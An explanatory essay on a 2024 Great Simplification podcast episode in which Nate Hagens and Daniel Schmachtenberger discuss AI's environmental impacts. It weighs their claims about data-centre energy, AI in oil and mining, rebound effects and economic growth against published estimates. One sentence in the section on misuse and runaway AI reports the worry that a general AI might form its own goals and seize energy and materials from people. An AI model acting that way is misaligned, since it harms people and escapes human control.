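# Nate Hagens and Daniel Schmachtenberger on the wide-boundary impacts of AI

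## The 2024 episode and the claim it set out to answer

"Silicon Dreams and Carbon Nightmares: The Wide Boundary Impacts of AI" is episode 132 of The Great Simplification, a podcast on energy, ecology and the economy. Its host, Nate Hagens, recorded the conversation with Daniel Schmachtenberger on 27 June 2024 and released it that July. The two argue that most public discussion of AI and the environment has the wrong focus. In their view, the electricity data centres use is the smallest part of AI's environmental effect. They expect far more damage from people using AI to extract more resources, grow the economy faster and concentrate power.

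Hagens is an educator and former college professor whose field is systems ecology. He has spent years studying how energy, money and materials fit together. Schmachtenberger is a founding member of the Consilience Project, which aims to improve public reasoning and debate. He studies catastrophic risk, the collapse of civilisations and the decay of institutions. Hagens had just returned from a conference on climate and energy technology, where speaker after speaker presented a product as good for the climate because it used AI. He doubted this and asked Schmachtenberger for a thirty-minute talk on the subject, but their conversation lasted well over an hour and a half.

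The 2024 episode was Hagens and Schmachtenberger's second long conversation about AI, and most of its vocabulary comes from the first. That conversation, *Artificial Intelligence and The Superorganism*, came out in May 2023 as episode 71 of The Great Simplification and ran three and a half hours.

### The vocabulary

Judging a technology with a wide boundary means counting its direct and indirect effects on all people, other species and later generations. A narrow boundary includes only the intended result, for a few parties, over a short time. In the 2023 episode of The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger gave the example of an organisation whose job is to reduce world hunger. Its next budget and its managers' reappointment depend on how many people it feeds. Fertiliser and pesticide raise that number, but they can also ruin topsoil, kill pollinators and create ocean dead zones, where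 the water holds too little oxygen for most animals. None of this damage is counted when the budget is set. The managers can cause it without being callous, because the goal they were given is too narrow.

Hagens calls the world economy a "superorganism", by which he means a single growth-seeking system that runs on energy and materials and that nobody steers. He says families, companies and states organise themselves around profit and leave the large decisions to the market, which cannot account for the effects of growth on soil, water or climate. He also argues that the economy has to keep growing for people to pay their debts, because banks create the money they lend but not the interest borrowers owe on it.

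Schmachtenberger's own term, the metacrisis, refers to the causes shared by many separate global risks. He holds that work on single risks gains only a little time while those causes remain. Preventing a disaster with AI, for example, would still leave the risk of one with engineered organisms, and saving the fisheries would do nothing for the soil. Hagens thinks the root problem is that the economy has to grow, whereas Schmachtenberger thinks growth is a by-product of rivals pursuing narrow goals. In his account, each gain in one party's security or wealth reduces another's, the other responds, and total use of energy and materials climbs without anyone intending it.

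### Misuse, runaway AI and the accelerant

Many warnings about AI concern bad actors. Drones built to inspect railways or plant trees, for example, could also be used to carry explosives to a power station. Other warnings concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An AGI might form its own goals and, because energy and materials are useful for nearly any goal, take them from us without being hostile. In 2023 Schmachtenberger took both dangers seriously, but he gave most weight to the danger from AI that works as intended and is used by ordinary companies, armies and governments with narrow goals. He described AI in that role as "an accelerant" to all the other risks rather than a separate one.

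His reason is that AI combines with other tools more widely than any earlier technology. Computation improves bioengineering, weapons, advertising, finance and the design of the next generation of chips, whereas owning a nuclear weapon does not make anyone better at bioengineering. Whoever develops AI for one good purpose therefore makes it easier for everyone else to use for their own purposes. Schmachtenberger himself makes the claim conditional. He says AI speeds up harm because the institutions that use it already do harm, and that a society with other goals would use it differently.

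The 2024 episode applies this idea to the environment. Schmachtenberger pictures three nested circles: the energy and materials that AI itself consumes, its use in extractive and polluting industries, and the growth it causes across the whole economy.

### The case that AI will help the climate

The Great Simplification's *Silicon Dreams and Carbon Nightmares* opens with the popular view it disputes, which the producers' summary criticises as "an almost frenzied optimism" about AI and climate solutions. Schmachtenberger accepts that AI has real benefits. It can improve models of melting ice and the atmosphere, and reduce waste in any process that can be optimised. With sensors along a gas pipeline, it can find leaks and direct repair crews to them, and perhaps soon robots. It might also help scientists achieve nuclear fusion, far better batteries and room-temperature superconductors. He had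 already granted most of this in 2023, when he also included crops that store more carbon and meat grown from cells.

He took the list from a paper that he called comprehensive and said was written the year before. But Rolnick, Donti and colleagues (2019) first posted the paper, *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, in June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Its 22 co-authors, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, looked for problems that machine learning could help with in thirteen areas, from power grids to finance.

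They were also more cautious than a listener to the episode would guess. They wrote that machine learning is "not a silver bullet", and that societies have had climate-friendly technologies for years and mostly failed to adopt them. They attached warning labels to individual ideas, including "Long-term" for fusion, whose main effect they expected after 2040, and "Uncertain Impact" for work on methane leaks and other fossil-fuel emissions, which might prolong the use of fossil fuels. They noted that innovations meant to cut emissions in oil and gas could raise them by making those industries cheaper to run. The source Schmachtenberger uses to represent the optimists already contains a good part of his reply to them.

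Two groups later estimated how much AI could cut emissions. One was the International Energy Agency (IEA). *AI and climate change*, a chapter of its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, estimated that existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings could avoid 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. That is four times the emissions the IEA expects from all data centres that year in its central case. Axios, in *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), gave the IEA's figure as around 5% of energy-related emissions. The total combines modest energy savings: about 10% from better control of a building's heating and cooling, 5 to 10% from better routes and driving, and a little over 2% from a better fuel mix in a cement works. The estimate excludes any breakthroughs and assumes widespread adoption, which the IEA said there is "no momentum" to ensure. Without widespread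 adoption, the effect in 2035 could be marginal, and rebound effects, where cheaper use leads to more use, could cancel it.

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, arrived at a much larger figure. They estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035 in just three sectors, against 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes from data centres. The breakdown is worth a look:

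| Sector | Annual saving by 2035 (billion tonnes) | What AI has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | Better grid management, which gets up to 20% more out of solar and wind plants |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9 to 3.0 | Alternative proteins with better taste and texture; at the top of the range, also as cheap as meat and milk in every category |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5 to 0.6 | More shared travel, cheaper batteries, better-placed chargers |

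At the top of the range, more than half of the saving comes from people giving up meat and dairy. To save the 3.0 billion tonnes, alternative proteins would need up to half the market by 2035. Stern and colleagues expect them to have 8 to 14% without AI. Most of the saving from vehicles depends on shared travel, which Rolnick and colleagues had marked "Uncertain Impact" because shared cars can draw passengers away from public transport.

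The omissions matter more than the optimism about food. Stern and colleagues did not count rebound effects or what AI does for emission-intensive activities, which are roughly Schmachtenberger's third and second circles. They acknowledge both omissions, which they made because they wanted to estimate only the potential savings. Their conclusion that the savings would more than offset AI's own emissions therefore compares AI's climate benefits with the first circle alone, and it could be entirely right without weakening his argument.

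Adoption has been slow so far. Eco-Business reported on the IEA's 2026 follow-up in *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The agency now thinks existing applications could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if they are deployed more widely. Energy companies told the agency that they are held back by a lack of digital skills, scattered data, cybersecurity worries and weak policy support.

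### Sure gains, speculative gains and the clock

In his reply, Schmachtenberger sorts the promised benefits by how confident anyone can be of them. He is certain that AI will help where sensors produce more data than people can read, and that it will deliver small efficiency gains that need no new science. But he thinks these benefits will barely change the energy and emissions curves, and he points out that oil companies are among the keenest users of the same techniques. The benefits that could change those curves depend on breakthroughs, and he sees no precedent that would justify much confidence that these will happen, especially by a given date.

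The IEA's number supports him on the size of the sure gains. Fuel combustion released about 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, so saving 1.4 billion tonnes would cut emissions by about 4%, assuming adoption goes well. That would be useful, but it would not reverse the rise in emissions.

His doubts about breakthroughs have held up less well. He relied on a remark he credited to Bill Gates, that AI speeds up work people already do fairly well but does little where they are stuck. His example was nuclear fission, where engineers have long used AI with only marginal results. That was a reasonable reading of the record in 2024, but AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics that people had tried and failed to solve. Mathematics differs from plasma physics because a proof needs no laboratory, but nobody can now assume that AI only helps where people were already making progress.

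The other half of his reply, about timing, is better. A new energy source helps the climate only after people have made it work and then built enough of it to replace existing sources. In the episode he said that fusion companies kept pushing back their dates, at that time to 2030, and that replacing the existing energy supply would take very long after that. He expects the world to cross planetary boundaries, the limits beyond which damage to the climate and other Earth systems may become irreversible, before that replacement is finished. If the race to fusion uses up the environment faster in the meantime, he thinks the race is a mistake.

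Fusion in late 2026 looks much as he would have predicted. Writing for the developer Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Shankland (2026) conceded in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that only one machine has ever got more energy out of fusion than it took to sustain the reaction. That machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, is a laser research facility, not a power station. The company's own demonstration machine, SPARC, was due to start operating "in coming months". Commercial plants come afterwards, and Tyler August (2026) reported in *Less Than 10 Years?* that the company has applied to connect to the grid in the 2030s. The first large prototype magnet for SPARC worked in 2021, and five years later the company was still preparing to switch the machine on.

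Helion, a rival with a more ambitious date, plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Its plant in Washington State is under construction, and investors were still putting in money in September, according to Stiffler's *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (2026). But a week earlier, Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found the company quietly hedging on when it would sell any power.

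AI could shorten the first stage. Rolnick and colleagues described how algorithms can choose which of a reactor's many settings to try next and predict the instabilities that damage the machine. AI might also shorten the second stage if it speeds up engineering and construction, though there is less evidence for that. The timing argument is weaker for technologies other than fusion. A better battery recipe may need no new kind of power station, and manufacturers might adopt it within a few years. Schmachtenberger names no year for the tipping points, so a listener cannot check how late is too late. The missing date hardly matters for fusion, because the gap between a first plant and a changed energy supply is so wide, but it could determine whether the timing argument holds for batteries.

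### The speakers' own caveats

Schmachtenberger said in the episode that he is not an expert on the exact energy figures or on supply chains, and that he was arguing from general principles he thinks hold. He invited good arguments against them and said "it would be awesome to be wrong about this". At the end he said he would still have liked to understand the data better, but decided to speak because hardly anyone was discussing the matter at this level. His colleagues at the Civilization Research Institute compiled a document of more than twenty pages with references, which Hagens linked in the show notes.

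These caveats work better for some of his claims than for others. Getting a paper's date wrong doesn't weaken an argument from principle. But the ranking of the three circles depends on how large each effect is, which can't be determined from principles alone.

At the start of the recording, Hagens says he thinks Schmachtenberger is right about the direction but hopes he is wrong about the magnitude. He expects energy shortages and other limits to arrive before the worst of what Schmachtenberger describes.

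## AI's own energy use and its use in oil and mining

Hagens and Schmachtenberger rank the three circles by size, and supporting that ranking takes numbers. The numbers for the first circle, AI's own footprint, are now fairly good. Those for the second, AI's use in extractive and polluting industries, are rougher, and one of the best known is hard to believe.

### What data centres use

Chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, which operators have to remove, often with water. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects that by 2027 a single rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The circuits contain gold, platinum and rare earth metals. Among AI's impacts, Schmachtenberger also counted the land data centres occupy and their effect on people living nearby. Where supply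 can't keep up with demand, electricity costs more, and poor households may no longer be able to afford it.

Schmachtenberger began with a ranking, which he credited to Bloomberg, in which data centres use more energy than all but 16 countries, and more than Australia or Italy. The comparison only works for electricity, because countries also burn oil, gas and coal directly in cars, boilers and furnaces. The ranking also covers all data centres, including those that store photographs and run banks. Schmachtenberger confirmed this when Hagens asked.

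The IEA estimates that all data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh the world used that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The IEA projects that data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, with consumption at AI-focused data centres tripling. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the agency's forecast for total consumption that year as 33,600 TWh. Data centres would then use about 3% of the world's electricity and account for just under a tenth of the growth in consumption since 2025. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about 2% of projected power-sector emissions.

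These forecasts could be too high or too low. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, and if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But people are also giving AI more demanding work, such as generating videos or running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer.

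AI can use a small share of the world's electricity and still use a large share of a county's. On a grid with spare capacity, a large, steady customer helps spread the fixed costs, and the IEA notes that prices can even fall. A tight grid needs new power stations and lines, and whether households help pay for them depends on how regulators divide the cost.

Water use also has local effects. Microsoft announced in its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) that it had for the first time replenished more water worldwide than it withdrew. But its withdrawals and consumption both rose, as Axios noted in *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026), and water returned to one river basin does not help a town in another.

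### Round-the-clock power and Microsoft's goal

Hagens assumed that an AI data centre needs power every minute of the year. Schmachtenberger agreed, and added that wind and solar power would therefore need storage. The computers that serve users do need almost constant power, but a data centre with batteries or its own generators can keep them running for a while without drawing on the grid. Operators need batteries anyway, because AI servers' demand can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. The IEA thinks data centres could hold 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. It suggests that grid operators give earlier connections to data centres that agree to cut their demand when power is short.

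Companies can also delay some of the computing. Engineers can save the state of a training run and resume it later, but chatbot users need their answers right away. Pausing a run leaves expensive chips idle, so companies will want something in return, such as an earlier connection to the grid.

Schmachtenberger also said that Microsoft had promised to run on renewable energy by 2030 and would probably fail because of AI. He seems to have merged two goals. Microsoft aimed to match its electricity use with renewables by 2025, which it did, and aims to become carbon negative by 2030, according to Stone in *Microsoft hits 2025 goal to match electricity demand with renewables*. Matching means that it bought as much renewable electricity over the year as it used, so it could still use gas power at night. Microsoft is developing at least two data centres that will rely on natural gas, in Texas and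 West Virginia.

The carbon goal is at greater risk. Microsoft reported that its total emissions rose 25% in a year. Part of the rise comes from an accounting change, because the company paused its use of certificates from existing renewable projects, which often add no new clean power. The rest comes mainly from building data centres. When Axios asked whether the company was still on track for 2030, its chief sustainability officer declined to say directly that it was. Schmachtenberger named the wrong goal, but he was probably right about the pressure on the company's climate goals.

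### From a better survey to a new well

Oil companies use AI to process seismic surveys, in which they send sound waves into the ground and record the echoes to work out where oil might be. Processing a three-dimensional survey used to take a year, and AI can cut that to about two weeks, according to consultants cited in Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. With a clearer picture of the rock, a company drills fewer dry wells, and some previously unprofitable prospects become worth drilling.

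Suppose an exploration well costs $50 million and a successful one finds 10 million barrels (the numbers are invented):

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration wells that find oil | 1 in 5 | 1 in 3 |
| Exploration cost per find | $250 million | $150 million |
| Exploration cost per barrel | $25 | $15 |
| Cost of developing the field and pumping, per barrel | $50 | $50 |
| Total cost per barrel | $75 | $65 |
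| Price per barrel | $70 | $70 |
| Result per barrel | $5 loss | $5 profit |

The oil was already there and its price didn't change, but the total cost fell by 13%. That is within the 10 to 20% reduction that industry analysts expect from AI and other digital tools, according to *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026). Schmachtenberger argues that the same thing happens in many places at once, in mining as well as oil, and that much of the newly profitable land is currently a functioning ecosystem.

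The table leaves out the effect on price. Extra oil lowers the price, so some of the new barrels replace oil from costlier fields. The rest are additional, because people burn more oil when it is cheap and take longer to switch to alternatives. *Expert Assessment* (2025) draws on interviews with two specialists who both thought AI could raise total extraction for this reason, though two opinions are not much evidence.

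The table also leaves out the damage done by carbon dioxide emissions, an externality that the company does not pay for. The figures in *Counting own goals* (2026), a paper on the digital sector's links with oil and gas, imply about 0.43 tonnes of emissions per barrel. A charge of $20 a tonne would add nearly $9 to the cost per barrel, and the field in the example would lose money again, even with AI.

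### How much oil AI adds

In the episode, Schmachtenberger said that 92% of oil companies have major contracts with AI companies to develop their extraction. The number probably comes from a survey in the consultancy EY's *Applying AI in oil and gas*, which found that more than 92% of oil and gas companies were investing in AI or planning to within two years. That figure includes companies that only had plans, and it would also include companies that built their own AI software for purposes other than extraction, such as payroll. Half of the executives surveyed said they had begun using AI to solve problems at work.

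Small oil and gas producers are less keen on AI than the majors. Energy Today reports in *Oil and gas majors surge ahead in AI usage* that 57% of small companies in the Dallas Federal Reserve's mid-2024 survey of operators in Texas, New Mexico and Louisiana neither used AI nor planned to.

The 92% figure does not show what Schmachtenberger said it did, but he was right that the oil and gas industry uses AI heavily, particularly its large companies. Exploration for oil and gas was one of the first uses of CUDA, the Nvidia software that lets its graphics chips do other calculations, according to *Counting own goals*. Oil and gas companies ran 11 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2000 and 24 in 2024, according to Oil Review Middle East's *Transforming oil and gas operations with AI*. Saudi Aramco credits AI with $2.6 billion of value in 2025.

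The amount of extra oil AI will help produce is harder to estimate. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that AI could help the industry recover 470 billion to 1,000 billion more barrels from existing fields. *Counting own goals* spreads this oil over the years to 2050, which gives 18 to 38 billion barrels a year. The world uses about 36 billion now, so the upper figure would double production. The paper calls the results "unrealistic, or even absurd" and concludes that nobody can yet assess the real effect.

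The IET article *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids* cites a more believable estimate for the United States from Goldman Sachs. The bank thinks AI could cut the cost of drilling a new well by about 30% and raise recoverable reserves by 8 to 20%, or 10 to 30 billion barrels. At the present rate, the world would use that much oil in three to ten months.

Will and Holly Alpine, two former Microsoft employees who run a campaign about the technology industry's work for oil companies, led the research for *AI-Driven Productivity Gains Enable More CO₂ Emissions than They Avoid* (2026), which estimates the emissions. They converted data and forecasts of AI's effects on fossil fuels and renewables into productivity gains, then fed these into a model of the world economy adjusted to match the IEA's projections for 2035. In the model, AI added 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon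 dioxide a year, or 1.2 to 4.8% of energy-related emissions in 2024, Inside Climate News reported. AI would have to improve renewables four to five times as much as it improves oil and gas to cancel out its help to fossil fuels. In the 64 scenarios, emissions fell only where AI gave fossil fuels no gain at all, Holly Alpine told Axios for *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026).

This is the best support so far for ranking the second circle above the first, although the most quoted comparison overstates it. News reports put the added emissions at three to 13 times those of data centres. As Common Dreams explained, that multiple includes only the fossil fuel gains and leaves out what AI does for renewables. The IEA's projection implies that data centres emit about 175 million tonnes today. The range of 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes is roughly three to ten times that amount.

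A model like this is only as accurate as its forecasts, and Wood Mackenzie's estimate shows how inaccurate forecasts about AI and oil can be. The Alpines also left out possible breakthroughs in fusion or long-duration storage. One of their advisers, Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute, told Axios he did not know how anyone would model those.

A larger gap is that they compare fossil fuels only with renewables. The IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes of possible savings come from using less energy in factories, vehicles and buildings. If fully achieved, those savings would offset the emissions the Alpines estimate, except at the top of their range. The second circle can therefore be several times larger than the first without making AI as a whole bad for the climate.

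The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US trade group, replied that its members are producing more energy while cutting emissions. That may be true of emissions from their own wells and pipelines, but most of the carbon in a barrel of oil enters the air when customers burn the fuel.

Estimates for mining are harder to find. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* warns that AI could extend deep-sea mining by cutting the cost of exploration and finding more deposits. Unlike oil drilling, some new mines would supply copper and lithium for grids and batteries, a difference Schmachtenberger doesn't address. These mines can help cut emissions, even though they destroy whatever lived on the site.

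### The wider straw

In March 2024, a few months before the episode with Schmachtenberger, Hagens released a short solo talk called *Peak Oil, AI, and the Straw*. Peak oil is the point at which world oil extraction reaches its maximum before declining permanently. Hagens compared an oil field to a milkshake and drilling technology to a straw. He said fracking, which cracks shale to force out the oil, mostly acted as a wider straw, adding a little oil but mainly bringing depletion closer.

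He expects AI to do the same. Operators in American shale fields were already using it to fracture two or three wells at once, and he estimated each well takes 10,000 tons of sand. Faster extraction also uses up other materials faster.

Hagens doubted that AI would much change the overall curve of oil production, because the people who find and pump oil are already highly specialised and skilled. He said it might raise the share of oil that drillers recover from the rock from 5–8% to 7–10%, which would mean 25 to 40% more oil from the same rock, well above Goldman Sachs's estimate. AI would then increase the amount of recoverable oil as well as the speed of extraction, but he was sceptical that this would happen.

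The argument also depends on how fast output from existing wells declines. In the 2024 episode Hagens said it falls by 6 to 7% a year, though the show notes give no source for the rate. The world uses roughly 100 million barrels of liquid fuel a day, so at that rate companies have to add 6 to 7 million barrels a day of new production every year to keep output level. They had managed this so far. Total output of liquid fuels had just reached a record when Hagens gave his talk, but he objected that the total includes ethanol and gas liquids, and that output of crude oil alone was still below its November 2018 peak. Extracting oil faster increases the amount of production that companies have to replace each year, because a field that is drained sooner also declines sooner.

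### Which limit comes first

Hagens expects energy limits to come first because AI needs more power while also helping to use up the fuel. In the 2024 episode, he predicted brownouts "very soon". He saw some good in that, since AI might make the public aware of energy limits that he and others had warned about for years without success.

Schmachtenberger doubts that the limit will hold. He says people have always used better technology to find more resources when supplies dwindle, and that AI reveals new deposits and makes unprofitable ones worth exploiting. Melting ice also opens up the Arctic and Antarctica. He cites an estimate of $50 trillion in mineable assets in Antarctica and thinks the treaty that protects it has lasted only because easier deposits existed elsewhere. He considers both Hagens's scenario and his own bad. If resources ran short without preparation, armies would keep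 their fuel while poor people went hungry. If resources did not run short, the planet would go on heating.

Since then AI has run into physical limits other than fuel supply. The IEA describes long waits for grid connections and shortages of gas turbines and memory chips, which make the fastest growth before 2030 less likely. In the same March 2024 talk, Hagens repeated Elon Musk's prediction that AI's energy use would grow tenfold within six months and tenfold again in the next six, and called such growth clearly unsustainable. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025.

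The companies' response is closer to what Schmachtenberger would expect. Developers who cannot get a grid connection are planning their own gas-fired power stations, mostly in the United States, and the IEA thinks these could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. But turbines are scarce, and developers have to build 30 to 70% more generating capacity than a data centre needs to guarantee a steady supply. The IEA also expects that easing today's shortages could let demand grow faster after 2030. So far the lack of grid connections has delayed growth and pushed some of it towards fossil fuel.

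The war in the Middle East began in February 2026, according to BRG's *AI in Energy Report 2026* (2026), and disrupted shipments of liquefied gas through the Strait of Hormuz. Gas prices in Asia and Europe rose to their highest since the crisis of 2022–23, and in March the IEA published advice on protecting households and businesses from oil shocks. Even so, the IEA forecast in its mid-year update that world electricity demand would grow faster, by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, partly because of data centres. In November, in *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world* (2026), the IEA still called the shock "unprecedented" and said its lasting effects would depend on how long it continued.

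The blocked strait partly supports Hagens, who warned in March 2024 that conflict over energy would cut supply before geology did, and named the Middle East. But the blockage is little evidence of how much oil and gas remains underground, and supply can recover once the war ends. People worry about electricity prices and object to data centres near their homes, but they have not accepted that the world's oil is finite, as Hagens hoped they would.

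The two men agreed more than their exchange suggests. In the talk about the straw, Hagens had already admitted that AI might keep the economy growing until damage to the oceans and the climate limits growth. Before AI, he had expected a financial crisis to come first.

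## Efficiency, economic growth and the Jevons paradox

Most of the savings that might offset AI's help to oil companies come from efficiency, but Hagens and Schmachtenberger expect those savings to disappear. When energy is used more efficiently, people find more uses for it, and total consumption can rise. Hagens predicted "the mother of all Jevons paradoxes" in his March 2024 talk.

### Rebound and backfire

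In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because cheaper steam power would attract new users. Economists now express the effect as a share of the saving that engineers expected. The energy economist David Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, gives the formula (he is not the Stern of *Green and intelligent*):

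rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose the drivers in a town use 100 units of fuel, and new engines cut the fuel needed per mile by 10%. If they drive as far as before, they will use 90 units.

| | Same driving | 6.5% more driving | 15% more driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel used | 90 | 95.85 | 103.5 |
| Saving | 10 | 4.15 | −3.5 |
| Rebound | 0% | 58.5% | 135% |

In the last column, the town burns more fuel than it did with the old engines. Economists call a rebound above 100% backfire, and this is the Jevons paradox in the strict sense. With a 10% efficiency gain, backfire begins once driving rises by more than 11.1%. Hagens gave the threshold as 10% in the episode, which is roughly correct.

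### What 36% and 63% can show

As evidence, Hagens said on The Great Simplification that the world had become 36% more energy-efficient since 1990, yet its energy use had risen 63%. The show notes give 1996 as the starting year, which is more likely. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reports that world energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1971, and at that rate a 63% rise takes 25 years.

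Hagens's figures show that economic growth outran efficiency, but not that efficiency caused the growth. If energy use rose by 63% while energy per dollar of output fell by 36%, output must have risen by 155%, because 1.63 ÷ 0.64 is 2.55. These figures are consistent with a rebound of either zero or 100%. If the economy would have grown by 155% anyway, energy use would also have risen by 155% without the efficiency gains, so the gains saved a great deal of energy and the rebound was zero. If the economy could have grown by only 63% without the gains, energy use would have risen by the same 63% that it did with them, and the rebound was 100%.

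*The Generalized Jevons Paradox and the Future of Energy*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Oman, Espagne and Fressoz (2026), has the same weakness. The three economists compared the world's economic output per tonne of greenhouse gas with its total emissions from 1900 to 2023, and found that the two rose together very closely. But the two rise together whenever emissions grow and output grows faster, whatever the cause. The economists call their paradox an empirical observation and warn against reading it as an economic law.

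### How large the rebound is

To measure rebound, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the efficiency gain. The direct effect, such as extra driving by people with efficient cars, tends to be modest. The economy-wide effect is harder to estimate. It includes what drivers buy with the money they save, the fall in fuel prices when demand drops, and any extra growth.

Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of the rebound effect. The average rebound was 58% in the 21 that simulated whole economies with adjustable prices, and 71% in the 12 that used other methods. Individual results vary widely. The rebound was about 30% for the United Kingdom in one model and more than 100% for Scotland in another, largely because Scotland exports so much of its electricity. A third study estimated minus 2,716% for Brazil, which the reviewers call implausible. They give particular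 weight to a global study that found about 50%, and also think well of a newer method that produced an estimate of roughly 100% for the United States after four years.

Other economists think the worry is overdone. Stern cites a 2013 *Nature* article that called backfire a distraction and put the economy-wide rebound at 60% at most. He considers the evidence mixed himself, and says that some of the better recent studies estimate a rebound near 100% but that nobody has a definitive figure.

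*Reality Check* (2025), by Schmachtenberger's colleagues at the Civilization Research Institute, calls the Jevons paradox "empirically validated" and says that greater efficiency increases total resource use under market conditions. That goes too far, because most estimates of the rebound effect are below 100%, so efficiency usually saves some resources.

Even so, an ordinary rebound would greatly reduce the optimists' figures. The IEA thought existing AI applications could avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. If the rebound cancels 58 to 71% of that, about 400 to 590 million tonnes remain. This is still more than the 350 million tonnes the agency expects from data centres, but it would offset only the lowest of the Alpines' estimates of what AI adds by helping the fossil fuel industry. The carbon rebound could also be higher or lower than the energy rebound. In one of the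 studies Brockway and colleagues reviewed, the rebound cancelled only 40% of households' energy savings, yet total carbon emissions rose because the electricity they saved was already clean.

### Rebound from AI itself

Google reported that the energy used by a typical text prompt to its Gemini app fell 33-fold in a year, a figure quoted in *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026). Whether total energy use falls depends on demand. If people had sent 33 times as many prompts, it would not have fallen at all. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) explains that a direct rebound requires both an efficiency gain and demand that responds to it.

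*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) describes how AI can increase resource use even as it becomes more efficient. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million graphics chips in 2024, over a million more than the year before, although each generation does more work per unit of energy. Outside the data centre, Apple's AI features ran only on its newest iPhones, which gave people a reason to replace phones that still worked. Other effects have little to do with energy efficiency. For example, Amazon's recommendation system generates almost a third of the company's sales.

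The chip sales don't prove backfire, for the same reason Hagens's figures don't. Companies bought more chips partly because computing had become cheaper, but also because the models could do things no earlier model could at any price.

Some side effects help the climate. AI navigation cut emissions by an average of 3.4% in a study based on Google Maps users, and technology companies' long-term contracts help developers finance wind and solar farms. Luccioni and colleagues also acknowledge that people wrongly predicted runaway energy use during the dot-com boom. They give no overall rebound figure for AI and think it is too crude to ask whether AI is good or bad for the climate. A 2026 review, *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, found that research on these wider effects "remains limited and predominantly conceptual".

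### More money, more energy

Schmachtenberger's third circle is the growth AI causes across the economy, which would occur even if AI made nothing more energy-efficient. He argues that a larger economy needs more energy and materials even when the growth comes from software or finance. A software company may use few materials, but its employees and shareholders spend their money on houses, cars and flights. Hagens expects people to spend the gains on more shopping and trips to Disneyland.

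To suggest the scale, Schmachtenberger cited predictions that Nvidia would be worth $10 trillion by 2030 and that robots would make Tesla worth $25 trillion. These are poor evidence because a company's market value is what investors would pay for its future profits, and it can double without anyone producing more. He also mentioned a forecast of $13 trillion in "new market growth" from AI. If that means extra annual output, it is roughly a tenth of current world output.

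How much energy would that take? Hagens said in March 2024 that 100 units of economic growth need about 70 units of energy. His figures in the episode with Schmachtenberger imply less, whichever way one reads "36% more efficient":

| Meaning of "36% more efficient" | Growth in output | Growth in energy use | Energy growth per 100 of output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per dollar fell 36% | 155% | 63% | 41 |
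| Output per unit of energy rose 36% | 122% | 63% | 52 |

Part of the gap comes from compounding over decades. For small changes, the same figures imply that 1% more output goes with 0.5 to 0.6% more energy. Brockway and colleagues report that since 1971 output has grown by an average of 3.1% a year and energy use by 2.0%, or about 0.65% more energy for each 1% more output. So Hagens's figure of 70 is a little high as a rule for a single year and much too high over a generation.

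These ratios allow a rough estimate of the third circle. If AI made the world economy 1% larger, and the extra growth used energy at the same rate as past growth, energy use would rise by 0.5 to 0.7%. With today's mix of fuels, that would add about 175 to 245 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, at least as much as all data centres emit now. A 10% larger economy would add about 1.8 to 2.5 billion tonnes a year, which is at or above the top of the Alpines' range for the second circle. Schmachtenberger's ranking is therefore plausible if AI brings the growth its investors hope for. If the growth is small, the third circle may be smaller than the second. The estimate will be too high if the share of clean power keeps rising or if AI's growth needs less energy than past growth did.

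### The Garrett relation

Schmachtenberger supported the link between money and energy by referring to "the kind of Garrett relation type thing". Timothy Garrett, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Utah, proposed something more specific than he suggested. Garrett links the world's current energy use to all the economic output in history added together, after inflation:

energy use now = λ × (sum of all past output)

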